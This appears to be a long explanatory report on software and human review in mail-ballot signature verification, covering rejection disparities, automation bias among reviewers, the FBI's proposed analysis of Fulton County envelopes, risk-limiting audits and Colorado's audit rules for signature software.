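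In general elections over the same period, counties rejected an estimated 0.9% of ballots from White voters, 1.3% from Black voters and 1.5% from Hispanic and Asian voters, again for all reasons. Estimates by race can vary a good deal. For 2020 alone, the state auditor put the rate for Black voters at 2.5%, even without counting late ballots.

*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* looks only at signature mismatches, using surnames to classify voters in six general elections from 2019 to 2024. Its results for the whole state and four of its counties were:

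| Area | White surnames | Hispanic surnames | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Washington State | 0.46% | 1.03% | 2.2 |
| Yakima County | 0.09% | 0.39% | 4.2 |
| Benton County | 0.34% | 1.14% | 3.3 |
| Franklin County | 0.41% | 1.62% | 3.9 |
| Adams County | 0.70% | 3.04% | 4.3 |

If counties had rejected Hispanic voters' signatures at the same rate as White voters', about 4,000 more ballots would have counted across the six elections. But rejection rates also varied so much by county that Yakima County rejected a smaller share of signatures from Hispanic voters than Adams County did from White voters.

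The researchers blame bias among election workers for most of the gap. Hispanic and White voters returned ballots late at similar rates, 0.37% and 0.30%. The researchers reason that the Hispanic rate would be much higher if the gap came from Hispanic voters knowing less about voting by mail.

This comparison rules out less than the researchers suggest. A voter can know the deadline and still have a signature that has changed since registration. If Hispanic voters are younger on average, their signatures would match less often for that reason alone. The records also show only whether a ballot finally counted, so, as the researchers acknowledge, they couldn't tell whether some of the gap came from differences in who received a letter about a mismatch and who managed to answer it.

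The researchers then ran an experiment in which volunteers signed an assigned name twice, once on paper and once digitally. Names were assigned at random so that a Hispanic name didn't imply a Hispanic signer. The researchers showed the 24 pairs of signatures to 1,797 Washington residents, with the name printed above each pair. Every pair was genuine, but participants rejected those with Hispanic names more often.

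The weak point is the small number of signers. Nine volunteers wrote all the Hispanic names and 15 wrote the others. If two or three of those nine had inconsistent handwriting, the Hispanic names would have been accepted less often even without any bias, and recruiting more people to judge the same signatures wouldn't help. Inconsistent handwriting is a weaker explanation for another result. All the participants judged the same handwriting, but those who scored higher on a measure of pro-White and anti-immigrant bias accepted fewer of the signatures with Hispanic names. Their scores made no difference to how they judged the other signatures.

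The Washington State Auditor looked for bias in counties' decisions and found none, but it couldn't explain the gap. Its reviewers rechecked the signatures, which might have missed bias if they made the same mistakes about the same names as the county workers did.

Software that examines only the cropped signature can't be influenced by a printed name, which is an advantage. It could still do badly on some groups' signatures, perhaps because it was trained on too few examples or because the signatures on file are poor. It might also make mistakes on different voters than human reviewers do. In Rowan County, North Carolina, the voters whose signatures the software flagged were 67 years old on average, while in Washington, human reviewers reject young voters' ballots most often. These figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts flags before review and the other counts final rejections.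 But a county that replaced its reviewers with software might keep the same rejection rate while rejecting different voters' ballots.

### Where the 80% estimate comes from

*Bureaucratic Bias or Voter Side Factors* attributes the estimate that more than 80% of rejected signatures are genuine to Alex Street's *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024). Street started with plausible figures for how accurately people check signatures and how many signatures are invalid. He then calculated what share of rejections would be mistakes using Bayes' theorem, the rule behind the earlier formula for how many flagged signatures are forged. He didn't trace rejected ballots back to the people who had signed them. The calculation was about election workers, so it isn't direct evidence about software.

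In Washington, rejecting 0.5% of 24 million ballots for a mismatch gives about 120,000 rejections over five years. If 80% were mistakes, counties wrongly rejected 96,000 genuine signatures and correctly rejected 24,000 invalid ones. Under Street's earlier Ohio estimate of 32 mistakes for every correct rejection, only about 3,600 of the rejected signatures would have been invalid. Both error rates fit "more than 80%", but they imply very different numbers of invalid signatures.

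Even if 24,000 signatures were invalid, not all of them would be attempted fraud, because people who live together sometimes sign each other's envelopes by mistake, as Allard and colleagues mention. A reviewer who notices that a husband and wife have done this is right about the signatures, but if the county rejects both ballots, two eligible voters lose their votes. Whether to call that an error depends on whether the check is supposed to verify the handwriting or protect the vote.

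After an election, a state could pick 500 rejected ballots at random and ask the voters whether they had signed the envelopes. Some people wouldn't answer and a few might lie, but the survey would be better evidence than another calculation from assumed error rates. Asking voters whose envelopes the software had accepted would also provide some evidence about false acceptances, but this would require a far larger sample because there are so few forgeries.

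### The FBI and the Fulton County envelopes

The FBI has shown interest in using AI on envelopes from Fulton County, Georgia. In January 2026, agents seized about 700 boxes of material from the 2020 election, including about 150,000 mail ballots, ProPublica reported. Counties usually choose a threshold for processing ballots, and it is unclear what happens when someone chooses one to look for fraud.

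An FBI technology specialist told ProPublica that the outcome would depend on how large a mismatch had to be to count as a sign of fraud, and that whoever built the system would set that threshold.

Whoever builds the software has a lot of power over how many ballots it flags. President Trump lost Georgia in 2020 by 11,779 votes. Suppose the FBI ran all 150,000 envelopes through software that failed to match signatures at the same rate as North Carolina's. It would flag about 16,000, more than the statewide margin, even if every signature were genuine. A stricter threshold would flag more, and a lenient one might flag a few hundred. Anyone who wanted to announce a large number of suspicious ballots could get one by setting a strict threshold, without altering ballots or falsifying scores.

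ProPublica reported that some FBI staff were trying to ease the pressure to prove fraud by pointing out the limits of signature analysis, and that people inside the bureau feared political influence on the results. Agency leaders kept pushing ahead. Counties, by contrast, are tempted to flag fewer envelopes, because each one they flag takes up staff time.

The project was still under discussion in June 2026, but its status was uncertain when ProPublica reported on it in July. It could not have decided whether any ballot counted, because Georgia had certified the result more than five years earlier, so it is a poor example of AI with final authority over ballots. It does show why publishing a threshold isn't enough unless the public also knows who chose it and for what purpose.

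Washington's rules deal with part of this problem. The Washington Administrative Code's *Examination of signature verification system* requires the secretary of state to approve signature software before a county can use it. The software must also have a confidence level that the county can set to the approved figure. A companion rule in the same code, *Signature verification system approval report* (2007), requires a written report stating the approved setting. The official who sets the number therefore has to put it on record before anyone knows which envelopes it will affect. A politically motivated secretary of state could still choose a bad number, but would find it harder to change it after seeing the results.

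### Errors that came out in Arizona

Arizona's petition cases are a rare example of outsiders finding a program's mistakes quickly. Candidates there must collect signatures to get on the ballot, and opponents can sue to have invalid ones struck out. In 2024 two election lawyers introduced a program called Veracity Petitions to find such signatures. Four lawsuits that relied on it failed after opposing lawyers checked its results and found that most were wrong, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *Automated petition review*. One of the opposing lawyers, Andy Gaona, blamed the "abject failure" of the software.

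Each signature challenged using the software appeared in a lawsuit, and the candidate's lawyers had a strong reason to check it before a deadline. They didn't need the program's code to do so. A voter whose envelope signature doesn't match has some of the same advantages, because the voter knows who signed it. When software accepts an envelope, no one has these advantages, because everyone directly involved is either content with the result or unaware of it.

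Veracity Petitions was still in business in 2026 and promised that lawyers and reviewers would check its results. Its older competitor, Signafide, has at least two people check each signature before flagging it. Both checks apply only to signatures the software marks as suspicious, so they wouldn't catch invalid signatures the software missed.

### Different error rates behind the same record

Even complete totals of accepted and rejected ballots may not show large differences between programs. For example, two hypothetical counties each receive 100,000 envelopes, 100 of them with forged signatures. In both counties, software accepts 30,000 signatures and people review the other 70,000, accepting 69,500 and rejecting 500. For simplicity, the example assumes that the reviewers catch every forgery that reaches them.

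| | County A | County B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Forgeries accepted by software | 1 | 60 |
| Forgeries rejected by people | 99 | 40 |
| Genuine signatures rejected by people | 401 | 460 |

County A's software accepts 1% of forgeries and County B's accepts 60%, yet both counties would report that software accepted 30% of signatures and officials rejected 0.5% of ballots. Publishing the two thresholds might not reveal the difference either. Election officials could reveal it by testing each program, at the setting used in the election, on signatures known to be genuine or forged.

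Totals help an individual voter even less. Joshua Kamalo of Maui returned his ballot two weeks before the November 2024 election, and a week later received a letter saying that the county couldn't verify his signature, the Associated Press (2024) reported. His daughter and two of his coworkers had the same problem. Four cases among people who know each other could be a coincidence, or could come from one strict reviewer, poor signatures on file or a badly configured machine. To find out which, the county would need to have recorded who or what judged each envelope, which signature on file was used for comparison, and why the two didn't match.

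## Whether human review can replace public inspection

Colorado, California and Nevada let software accept a signature but require people to examine the envelope before anyone rejects the signature. If those people do the job well, voters have much less reason to care how the software works, because a low score leads to little more than a closer look from someone who can explain the decision. On this view, a state can keep using software the public cannot inspect as long as a person makes every final rejection.

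Whether that is right depends on what the reviewers can actually do. At a minimum, they need:

- enough time to compare the signatures properly
- training that includes cases the software got wrong
- evidence besides the software's result, such as older signatures on file
- the authority to disagree with the software, and the willingness to use it

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists similar conditions and adds that overruling a machine must not harm a reviewer's career in an office that judges staff by their speed. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor, says reviewers may also hesitate to overrule a machine for fear that it will turn out to be right. A worker who ignores a warning and clears a forged envelope may later have to explain why, while one who rejects a genuine envelope may never learn of the mistake, especially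 if the voter doesn't answer the county's letter.

Time is probably the hardest of these to provide. ProPublica reported that officials typically have only seconds to review each signature. Suppose the software leaves 70,000 envelopes for teams of two to review. At ten seconds an envelope, the review takes about 390 hours of staff time, and at two minutes it takes about 4,700. A county that bought the software to save staff time has a reason to keep reviews short.

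### Experiments on people who see a machine's answer

No published experiment seems to have tested election workers on signatures that software had flagged. The closest evidence comes from face recognition, where software also compares a similarity score with a threshold.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, showed 129 adults 78 pairs of faces. In half of the pairs, both faces belonged to the same person. Each pair disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants said whether the faces matched, saw the answer of a simulated recognition system, and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

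The system's answers raised participants' accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. They would have done much better by always agreeing with the system, so they must have rejected a lot of good advice. They also accepted bad advice. On the six pairs the system got wrong, its answer reduced their accuracy by almost a third when they had ten seconds to look, and by about 45% when they had two or five. Participants switched to the system's wrong answer most often when they were unsure. Those who had called their first answer a guess did so a third of the time, compared with 6.7% for those who had felt certain.

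Participants relied on the system more when they had less time. They weren't significantly more likely to accept its mistakes, but the system made only two at each time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

Deciding whether two face images show the same person is similar to signature review. But the participants were untrained, and they could no longer see the faces when the system's answer appeared. An election worker can look at both signatures again, which should make a wrong answer easier to resist.

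Image quality may also affect how much reviewers rely on an algorithm. In *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, an algorithm's answer swayed people more when surgical masks covered part of the faces. If signatures work the same way, a poor stylus signature on file could make both a flag more likely and the reviewer more willing to believe it.

Training may help reviewers reject wrong AI advice. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Both groups identified aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. The task resembles the feature-by-feature signature comparison that election workers learn, though signatures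 vary far more than aircraft do.

These percentages look low partly because they include trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The cadets had received AI training, but they also differed from the public in other ways and took the test three years later, so training may not explain the whole gap.

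Professionals make these mistakes too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images with help from AI. They switched to the AI's answer on whether the share exceeded 25% in only 67 of 560 assessments, but 38 of those switches replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make such mistakes more frequent, but it made the estimates less accurate. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and did significantly worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, whatever their experience.

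The evidence that reviewers defer to machines is mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine despite evidence that it is wrong, and four that didn't. All four used experts doing tasks like their real work. Five of the nine recruited online workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and have little reason to care about the answer. Those experiments probably exaggerate how far a conscientious election worker would defer to a machine. But election workers get at most about a day's training, so they aren't experts in the way radiologists are.

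### Why a flag differs from ordinary advice

In Hua and colleagues' experiment, the machine was usually right, but most flags on ballot envelopes are false alarms. A worker who has checked 200 flagged envelopes without seeing an obvious forgery may well stop taking flags seriously.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate signature-checking software would flag fewer genuine voters, but reviewers would trust its flags more, so review might give less protection to the genuine voters it still flagged. If the software is often wrong, reviewers may instead learn to approve every signature it flags, including forgeries.

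The threshold for flagging envelopes also affects what reviewers expect. In Clark County, where people review at least three quarters of envelopes, a flag carries little information. In a county that flags only 2%, a reviewer would reasonably suspect that something is wrong with each one. That suspicion alone could lead reviewers to reject valid signatures, because no two signatures by one person are identical and anyone who expects a difference can find one.

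Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, tested the effect of expectations more directly. They told 149 people that software had found three possible matches for a robber's face, and randomly assigned the faces confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. Participants rated the face with the highest score as most similar to the robber, at 4.2 out of 7, compared with 3.2 for the face with the lowest score. But they were no more likely to pick that face as the robber.

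In a second task, Stewart and Kukucka attached random biographical details to the faces, and these influenced participants more than the score had. Of the participants who picked someone, 51% chose the man with a supposed record of similar crimes, while 26% and 23% chose the other two. The second task used different faces, so the comparison with the first isn't exact. But the results suggest that a county worried about bias should look at everything on a reviewer's screen, including the voter's name and address, not only the score.

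### Following the machine for some people and not others

Reviewers can also trust the machine about one group and doubt it about another. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews research on judges who use risk scores. In one study, judges followed 70% of recommendations, while other studies found that judges often overruled them. In sentencing, a defendant's age, job, marital status and race all helped predict when judges would depart from the advice. The review also describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen, in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate overall but affected high-risk Black and white defendants differently.

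Judging whether someone will reoffend is very different from comparing two signatures, because nobody can check the answer by looking. The 70% agreement rate also doesn't measure how many judges deferred to the software, since some would have reached the same decision without it. Reviewers' habits can change, too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* mentions a Kentucky study in which judges adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. A county that tested its reviewers when it bought the software might get a different result two elections later.

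Reviewers may also fail to notice that the software itself is unfair. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The participants followed an AI's advice just as readily whether or not its designers had programmed it to be fair, according to EU Policy Lab (2025). Election workers would be less able to notice unfairness, because they see only the envelopes that the software flagged. If it flagged one group three times as often as another, they could not tell by examining any individual envelope.

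### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that rely on people to supervise government algorithms. He argued that people mostly can't do the supervising these policies expect, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools. In his view, this creates a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the reviewer is blamed instead of the officials and vendors who chose the system.

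A county could answer complaints about its closed software by pointing to the workers who review the envelopes it flags. If a ballot was wrongly rejected, the county could then blame two workers who had ten seconds to look at the envelope.

Green wants institutions, rather than individual reviewers, to be responsible for oversight. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed form of human review works, and give the public a say. Human review would then depend on public inspection and could hardly replace it, though the public would inspect how the review performs more than how the software works.

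His criticism applies best to reviewers who have only the machine's output to go on, so the design of the review matters a great deal. Signature reviewers have two signatures in front of them and often several more on file. A legislature can also tell them what to do when they are unsure, whereas most of the experiments gave no such instructions.

### Ways to design the review

Hiding the score from reviewers is the easiest change, but it may achieve the least. If reviewers receive only flagged envelopes, they already know the result for each one. Hiding the score would still keep them from treating a very low score as proof.

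The order of the envelopes should be random for the same reason. Stewart and Kukucka describe an earlier study in which fingerprint examiners spent longer on whichever print came first in a shuffled list, and more often declared it a match. Gibb and Riemen (2023), in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment*, describe an office that is considering hiding scores and shuffling the list, although they want more research first. Its examiners already analyse the crime-scene mark before they see the reference print, so that they don't look for features they expect to find. An election worker could likewise study the envelope signature before opening the voter's record.

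To hide the flag from reviewers, a county has to mix in signatures that the software accepted. In North Carolina's pilot, adding one accepted signature for every flagged one would have doubled the reviewers' work, but they would still have seen only about a fifth of all envelopes. Adding just a few wouldn't be enough, because if nine out of ten envelopes in the pile are flagged, reviewers can safely assume that the next one is too.

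Mixing exposes voters whose signatures the software had already accepted to the mistakes of human reviewers. The county could avoid this by using signatures from earlier elections, so that no current ballot is affected. It could also add known forgeries, much as Stewart and Kukucka suggest adding faces of people known to be innocent. The county would then learn how often its reviewers make each kind of mistake.

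Once reviewers can't tell which signatures the software flagged, they can record a decision before seeing the software's result. Green considers this promising. But participants in Hua and colleagues' study also answered first, and many still gave up a correct answer afterwards. A county would need to keep the first decision on record and ask reviewers for a reason if they changed it. Not showing reviewers the software's result at all might work even better.

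Using two reviewers from different parties makes it harder to reject ballots for partisan reasons, but both can still believe the same flag. They can also influence each other. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment with 376 volunteers in which an earlier decision about two faces swayed people's judgements, whether that decision supposedly came from a computer or a person. This is a good reason for Colorado's two judges to work separately.

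A presumption that the signature is valid tells reviewers what to do when they can't decide. It can also make rejecting a signature more work than accepting it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Under North Carolina's instructions, overruling the software when it flagged a signature took much less work than following it. Brinson Bell told the county boards to accept a signature as soon as its general style, spacing and proportions were consistent with the one on file. To reject it, they had to examine individual letters, check every other signature in the voter's record and rule out innocent explanations.

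A high standard of proof also protects genuine voters. Together, these two rules are probably the best protection in this group of designs, and they need no new technology. But like Colorado's two-judge rule, they let more forgeries through, and a board may have to accept a signature that most of its members suspect.

Reviewing unclear marks on ballots is simpler. The screen can show the mark without the software's interpretation, and the reviewers have the same evidence the software had. They may have more if the software processed only one oval and they can see the whole page.

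None of these experiments compared the designs using signatures. A county could do so fairly cheaply by giving its reviewers 400 signature pairs of known origin and randomly marking half as flagged. If reviewers rejected more genuine signatures among the marked pairs, the difference would show how much the flag influenced them. The county could then repeat the test with a presumption of validity, or with the reviewers working alone.

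### What North Carolina's reviewers did

Reviewers in North Carolina did not just accept the software's flags; they overturned about 97% of them. The boards worked under a presumption of validity and had several signatures to look at, which may explain why their decisions differed from the laboratory results.

They also knew they were testing the software. Brinson Bell's instructions described the manual review as a way to help evaluate the software's accuracy, and the state asked counties for any research showing that a flagged signature was really a match. People asked to look for a machine's mistakes will probably find more of them than people who think the machine is helping them find fraud.

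No vote depended on the answers, either. In a close election, with party observers in the room, the same members might be more reluctant to reject a voter or more nervous about clearing a flagged envelope, and we can't determine which from the pilot.

A high overturn rate doesn't prove that review was careful, because a board that accepted every signature without looking would overturn every flag. Durham County's board cleared most of its flagged envelopes in one vote, and nobody can tell from that vote how closely the members examined each one.

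People could at least watch the reviews, unlike the software. The boards had to deliberate in open meetings and record each decision in a spreadsheet. Members of the public could view voters' signatures under supervision at the county office, though they couldn't copy or photograph them. An outsider who distrusted a decision could therefore look at much of the same evidence the board saw.

EDPS suggests that an office should presume a system is making the decisions when people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, an arrangement called "quasi-automation." This rule is useful for offices that can't show that their reviewers think independently. In elections, it would extend Austria's proposal to rejections by reviewers who routinely confirm the system's flag.

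### The envelopes that reviewers never see

Even perfect reviewers can correct only the decisions sent to them, so they never see a forgery that the software accepted. David Gerber of Parascript told ProPublica that trained people should be prepared to review about 10% of cases as a check on the machines. If those are the 10% with the lowest scores, a good imitation will still get through. A county would also have to sample the accepted envelopes, which is a form of audit.

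The software also determines whose ballots get a second look. Suppose two groups each have 50,000 genuine voters, and the software flags 5% of one group and 15% of the other. That sends 2,500 envelopes from the first group to reviewers and 7,500 from the second. If the reviewers wrongly reject 4% of the genuine signatures they see from each group, they reject 100 ballots from the first group and 300 from the second. Anyone who checked only the reviewers' decisions would find no bias, because the whole difference came from the flags.

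Most flagged voters will have their ballots accepted, but if an envelope waits several days for review and the reviewers reject the signature, the voter has less time to fix the problem. The voters who then have to answer a letter, find identification or visit an office will come more often from the group that the software flags more.

There seems to be no published study of how often signature software flags voters of different ages, races or disabilities. The age of the flagged voters in Rowan County is only weak evidence of a disparity. ProPublica reported that signature matching in general also leads to disproportionately many rejections of new, disabled and politically unaffiliated voters, but that doesn't show how much the software contributes. Washington's records show that rejection rates can differ between groups even where people do most of the comparing, so a county should compare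 delays and rejections under both systems before attributing a disparity to the software.

Panditharatne and colleagues classify signature software as "rights-affecting" and call for bias testing and monitoring of its error rates. Counties could start with flag rates. A county already knows which envelopes the software flagged and how old each voter is, and it may know whether the reference signature was made on paper or with a stylus. After every election, it could publish flag rates for each age group and, where known, each signature type without seeing the vendor's code.

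## Whether audits can replace public inspection

Publishing flag rates lets people check software by its results. The strongest argument against Austria's proposal takes this idea much further, to the claim that people don't need to understand how a system makes its decisions if they can reliably check those decisions.

*On the notion of “software independence” in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) defines a voting system as software-independent if an undetected error in its software can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Rivest and Wack were worried about touchscreen machines that kept only an electronic record of each vote. They argued that finding every mistake in a large program is close to impossible, and that even two swapped characters can cause trouble. If voters have checked a paper record of their choices, people can recount the paper whatever the software did.

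Rivest and Wack call a system strongly software-independent if officials can also correct a wrong outcome without rerunning the election. A paper trail that can reveal an error but has no legal standing as a ballot provides only weak software independence.

Appel and Stark (2020), in *Evidence-Based Elections*, point out that a hacker can replace a legitimate counting program with one that shifts votes. The program that experts approved in March may therefore not be the one running in November, and a readable program is no safer from this than a neural network. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants to inspect the software. Appel and Stark also regard hand counting as fallible. They want a meaningful paper trail and an audit of it, so that the election produces evidence that the reported winner won. Supporters of evidence-based elections would generally regulate the records more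 and the equipment less.

Rivest and Wack think voters should understand roughly how a system works, but not its technical details. They compare it to secure websites, which people use happily without understanding encryption. The comparison is a bit generous, because a bank customer will probably notice a wrong balance, while a voter has no similar way to notice that software accepted a stranger's forged envelope.

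### How a risk-limiting audit works

According to *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017), a risk-limiting audit must have a set minimum chance of correcting a wrong outcome and must never change a right one. The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. *Auditing Elections* explains that with a limit of 5%, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count whenever that count would show a different winner.

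Suppose scanners count 100,000 ballots and report 51,000 votes for Adams and 49,000 for Baker. If Adams didn't really win, the scanners must have recorded at least 1,000 of Baker's ballots as votes for Adams, or made a larger number of smaller mistakes, such as reading blank contests as votes for Adams. Either way, they recorded at least 1% of the ballots incorrectly.

Auditors draw ballots at random, read each one by eye and compare it with the machine's record of the same ballot. If 1% of the records are wrong, the chance that *n* ballots show no mistake is about 0.99 to the power *n*, which falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. So if 299 ballots all match their records, the audit can stop. In the simplest version, a single mismatch triggers a full hand count. Practical methods usually respond to a mismatch by drawing more ballots before resorting to a full count, and stop once the evidence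 for the reported winner is strong enough.

The number of ballots cast hardly affects the sample size. An election with a million ballots and the same percentage margin would also need a sample of 299, but a margin of 0.2% would need about 3,000. Bad records make the audit harder to pass. In a method from *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests* (2026), if the identifier on a sampled ballot doesn't appear in the electronic records, the auditors assume that the missing record showed a vote for the reported winner.

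Colorado has run risk-limiting audits statewide since 2017. According to Verified Voting's *Colorado Audit Laws*, the state draws the sample at a public meeting, the public may watch the audit, and the results are posted online. The Colorado Department of State's *2025 Coordinated Election Risk-limiting Audit Discrepancy Report* lists individual ballots on which the auditors and the machine disagreed. Gigafact (2025) reports that audits from 2019 to 2024 reviewed more than a million votes and found one that the voting systems had tallied incorrectly. The Department's *Statewide Bipartisan Post-Election Audit Complete* (2026) reports that the audit of the June 2026 primary confirmed the results.

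None of this depends on how the scanner works, so the same audit could cover marks read by a neural network. The auditors would need a clear rule for what counts as a vote, so the rule would have to be public even if the program weren't.

But the audit checks only the outcome, so it can miss errors that affect individual voters. With a 20-point margin, the same method needs only 29 matching ballots. If the software misread one ballot in 200, those 29 ballots would have only about a 14% chance of including a mistake. The audit would rightly confirm the winner, even though the software had misread the votes of 500 out of 100,000 voters. A county needs a separate test with a larger sample to measure how accurately its software reads marks.

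### What the count leaves out

A risk-limiting audit can't correct mistakes about which envelopes to open. Verified Voting's summary of the Colorado rules lists accepted mail ballots among those the audit covers, but not rejected ones. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* defines a "correct" outcome as "what a full manual tally of the paper trail would show."

Suppose Adams leads Baker by 300 votes among the accepted ballots. The county has also wrongly rejected 1,000 genuine envelopes, which contain 700 votes for Baker and 300 for Adams. Baker should have won by 100. A full hand count of the accepted ballots would still confirm Adams as the winner, because the other 1,000 ballots aren't in the pile. If the pile included forged ballots, the auditors would count those as valid too.

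The people who developed these audits know about the problem. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* recommends a "compliance audit" beforehand, to check that the paper trail is reliable enough to show who won. That audit could also include a check of signature decisions. For mail ballots, the case for checking results instead of software therefore depends on whether envelopes provide evidence as good as ballots do.

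Audits can nearly replace public inspection for rejected envelopes. The ballot is still sealed inside, so if a second look shows that the signature was genuine, officials can open the envelope and count the vote before the result is final. This resembles strong software independence. For accepted envelopes, people can still compare the signatures and may discover a forgery, but they can't find the ballot that came with it, so audits of these envelopes provide weak software independence at best.

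So an audit could most easily repair the mistakes that do the most harm to individual voters, but audits usually cover only what the machine accepts. In both cases, the auditors have to be able to recognise a mistake. Rivest and Wack warned that if audits are too complex or difficult to use, a software-independent system quickly becomes a software-dependent one.

### Colorado's audit of signature software

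Colorado lets software accept signatures and has a detailed rule for auditing it. The Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 7. Elections Conducted by the County Clerk and Recorder* (2024) requires a county to pull at least the first 150 envelopes it receives and have a bipartisan team review the signatures that the software accepted. After that, the county must randomly sample at least 5% of machine-accepted signatures every day.

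If both judges on the team would have refused even one of these signatures, the county must immediately stop using the software and notify the state. The county and the state must then find and fix the cause. The Colorado Department of State's *Notice of Permanent Adoption* (2025), issued that December, changed other rules on signature checking but not this one. Washoe County, Nevada, checks a smaller share, at least 1% of the signatures its software accepts.

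Colorado's rules are much less strict for human judges than for software. Since the December 2025 changes, counties have had to review 2% of each judge's signature decisions or 50 decisions, whichever is less. A judge who decides 10,000 signatures may have only 50 of them checked, while a county whose software accepts 10,000 must check at least 500. A judge who applies the procedures incorrectly gets more training or is removed from checking signatures, but one judge's mistake doesn't stop the others from working.

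Colorado's software audit checks only for signatures the device should not have accepted. The device must not accept a signature "that a reasonably trained election judge would reject," and the auditors review only its acceptances. Nobody has to check whether it flags too many genuine signatures, or flags some groups more than others. Hall and Leuallen report in *How three fraudulent ballots got through the mail-in voting process* that the equipment in Mesa County set aside about half of early envelopes in 2024. Software that sent every voter over 80 to human review would pass the audit.

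It is also unclear why 5% is the right number. MIT Election Lab (2023) found almost no research on fixed-percentage audits, and state laws didn't seem to it to rest on rigorously defended criteria. *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California* (2009) distinguishes audits designed to find at least one error from those designed to limit the risk of confirming the wrong winner. Colorado's signature audit is the first kind, and its sample doesn't grow when a contest is close.

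### What a clean sample can show

If *p* is the share of machine-accepted signatures that the judges would refuse, the chance of finding none in a random sample of *n* is about (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest value of *p* still compatible with a clean sample at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 150 signatures, this upper bound is about 2%. For 3,000, it is about 0.1%.

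The opening check is weaker than a 2% bound would require. The rule calls for 150 envelopes, but the judges review only the signatures the software accepts. If it accepts half, as in Mesa County, they review 75 signatures and the bound rises to almost 4%. The calculation also assumes a random sample, but the check uses the first envelopes to arrive, and people who vote early may have steadier or shakier signatures than those who vote late.

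Tests before an election can also miss faults that only appear later. Rivest and Wack describe a voting machine that lost 4,400 votes because it could hold only 3,000, not the 10,000 that officials expected. Rivest and Wack doubted that testing the machine alongside the election would have caught the problem. Similarly, a scanner that slowly gathers dirt could produce good signature images on the first day and bad ones two weeks later, so Colorado has good reason to keep checking every day.

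Suppose a county's software accepts 60,000 signatures over the whole election and the county checks 5% of them, or 3,000. If the judges find nothing wrong, there could still be up to about 60 wrong acceptances. The chance that a sample includes at least one of *k* wrong acceptances is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*, where *f* is the share of acceptances in the sample:

| Wrong acceptances | Chance that a 5% sample includes one | Chance that a 1% sample includes one |
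|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 5% | 1% |
| 14 | 51% | 13% |
| 59 | 95% | 45% |
| 299 | more than 99.9% | 95% |

A 5% sample is therefore quite good for detecting that something has gone badly wrong, but poor for finding a handful of forgeries. If the software accepted 1% of the 60,000 in error, the judges would almost certainly see at least one of the 600 mistakes.

The judges might not recognise a forgery, however. In an earlier example, each judge passed 30% of forgeries, so two judges working independently would both refuse only 49% of them. At that rate, the chance of catching at least one of 14 wrong acceptances falls from 51% to 29%, and there would have to be 121 wrong acceptances, not 59, for a 95% chance of catching one. Even a very large sample may be nearly useless against a practised forger. Colorado also tells judges to accept a signature if it is more likely than not the voter's, so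 they should pass one that is merely suspicious.

Whether 60 wrong acceptances matter depends on the margin. They could change the winner of a contest decided by 40 votes, but not one decided by 5,000. To have a 95% chance of including at least one of 40 wrong acceptances, the county would have to sample about 7% of the 60,000 envelopes, or 4,300. With judges who catch only 49% of forgeries, it would need about 15%. Either sample would be manageable for a close race, and a state could require it, but a county doesn't know how close a race is until it has counted the ballots, and by then it has opened the envelopes.

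### The missing results

Counties must send the state a report on their signature software audits within 90 days of Election Day. Election results are normally final by then, whereas a risk-limiting audit must finish before they are. The rule doesn't require anyone to publish the reports, and no audit results seem to have been published. MIT Election Lab found no reporting standards for audits in general and called data on their results "surprisingly difficult to find."

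The reports would be worth reading because Colorado's stopping rule is so sensitive. In the June 2022 primary, eight counties tried out an audit of 4,410 randomly selected signature decisions, most of them acceptances, according to CCCA's *Signature Verification Audit Update* (2022), a presentation to county clerks. The auditors would have refused 11 signatures that election judges had accepted, or at least 0.25% of the acceptances.

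If auditors objected to the software's acceptances at the same rate, a sample of 3,000 would produce about seven objections, and one would be enough to stop the machine. Software that accepts only near-exact matches may well do better than people. But two judges may also hesitate to object if doing so would shut down the machine in the busiest week of the year. Some counties may also have stopped their machines without anyone outside the election offices hearing about it.

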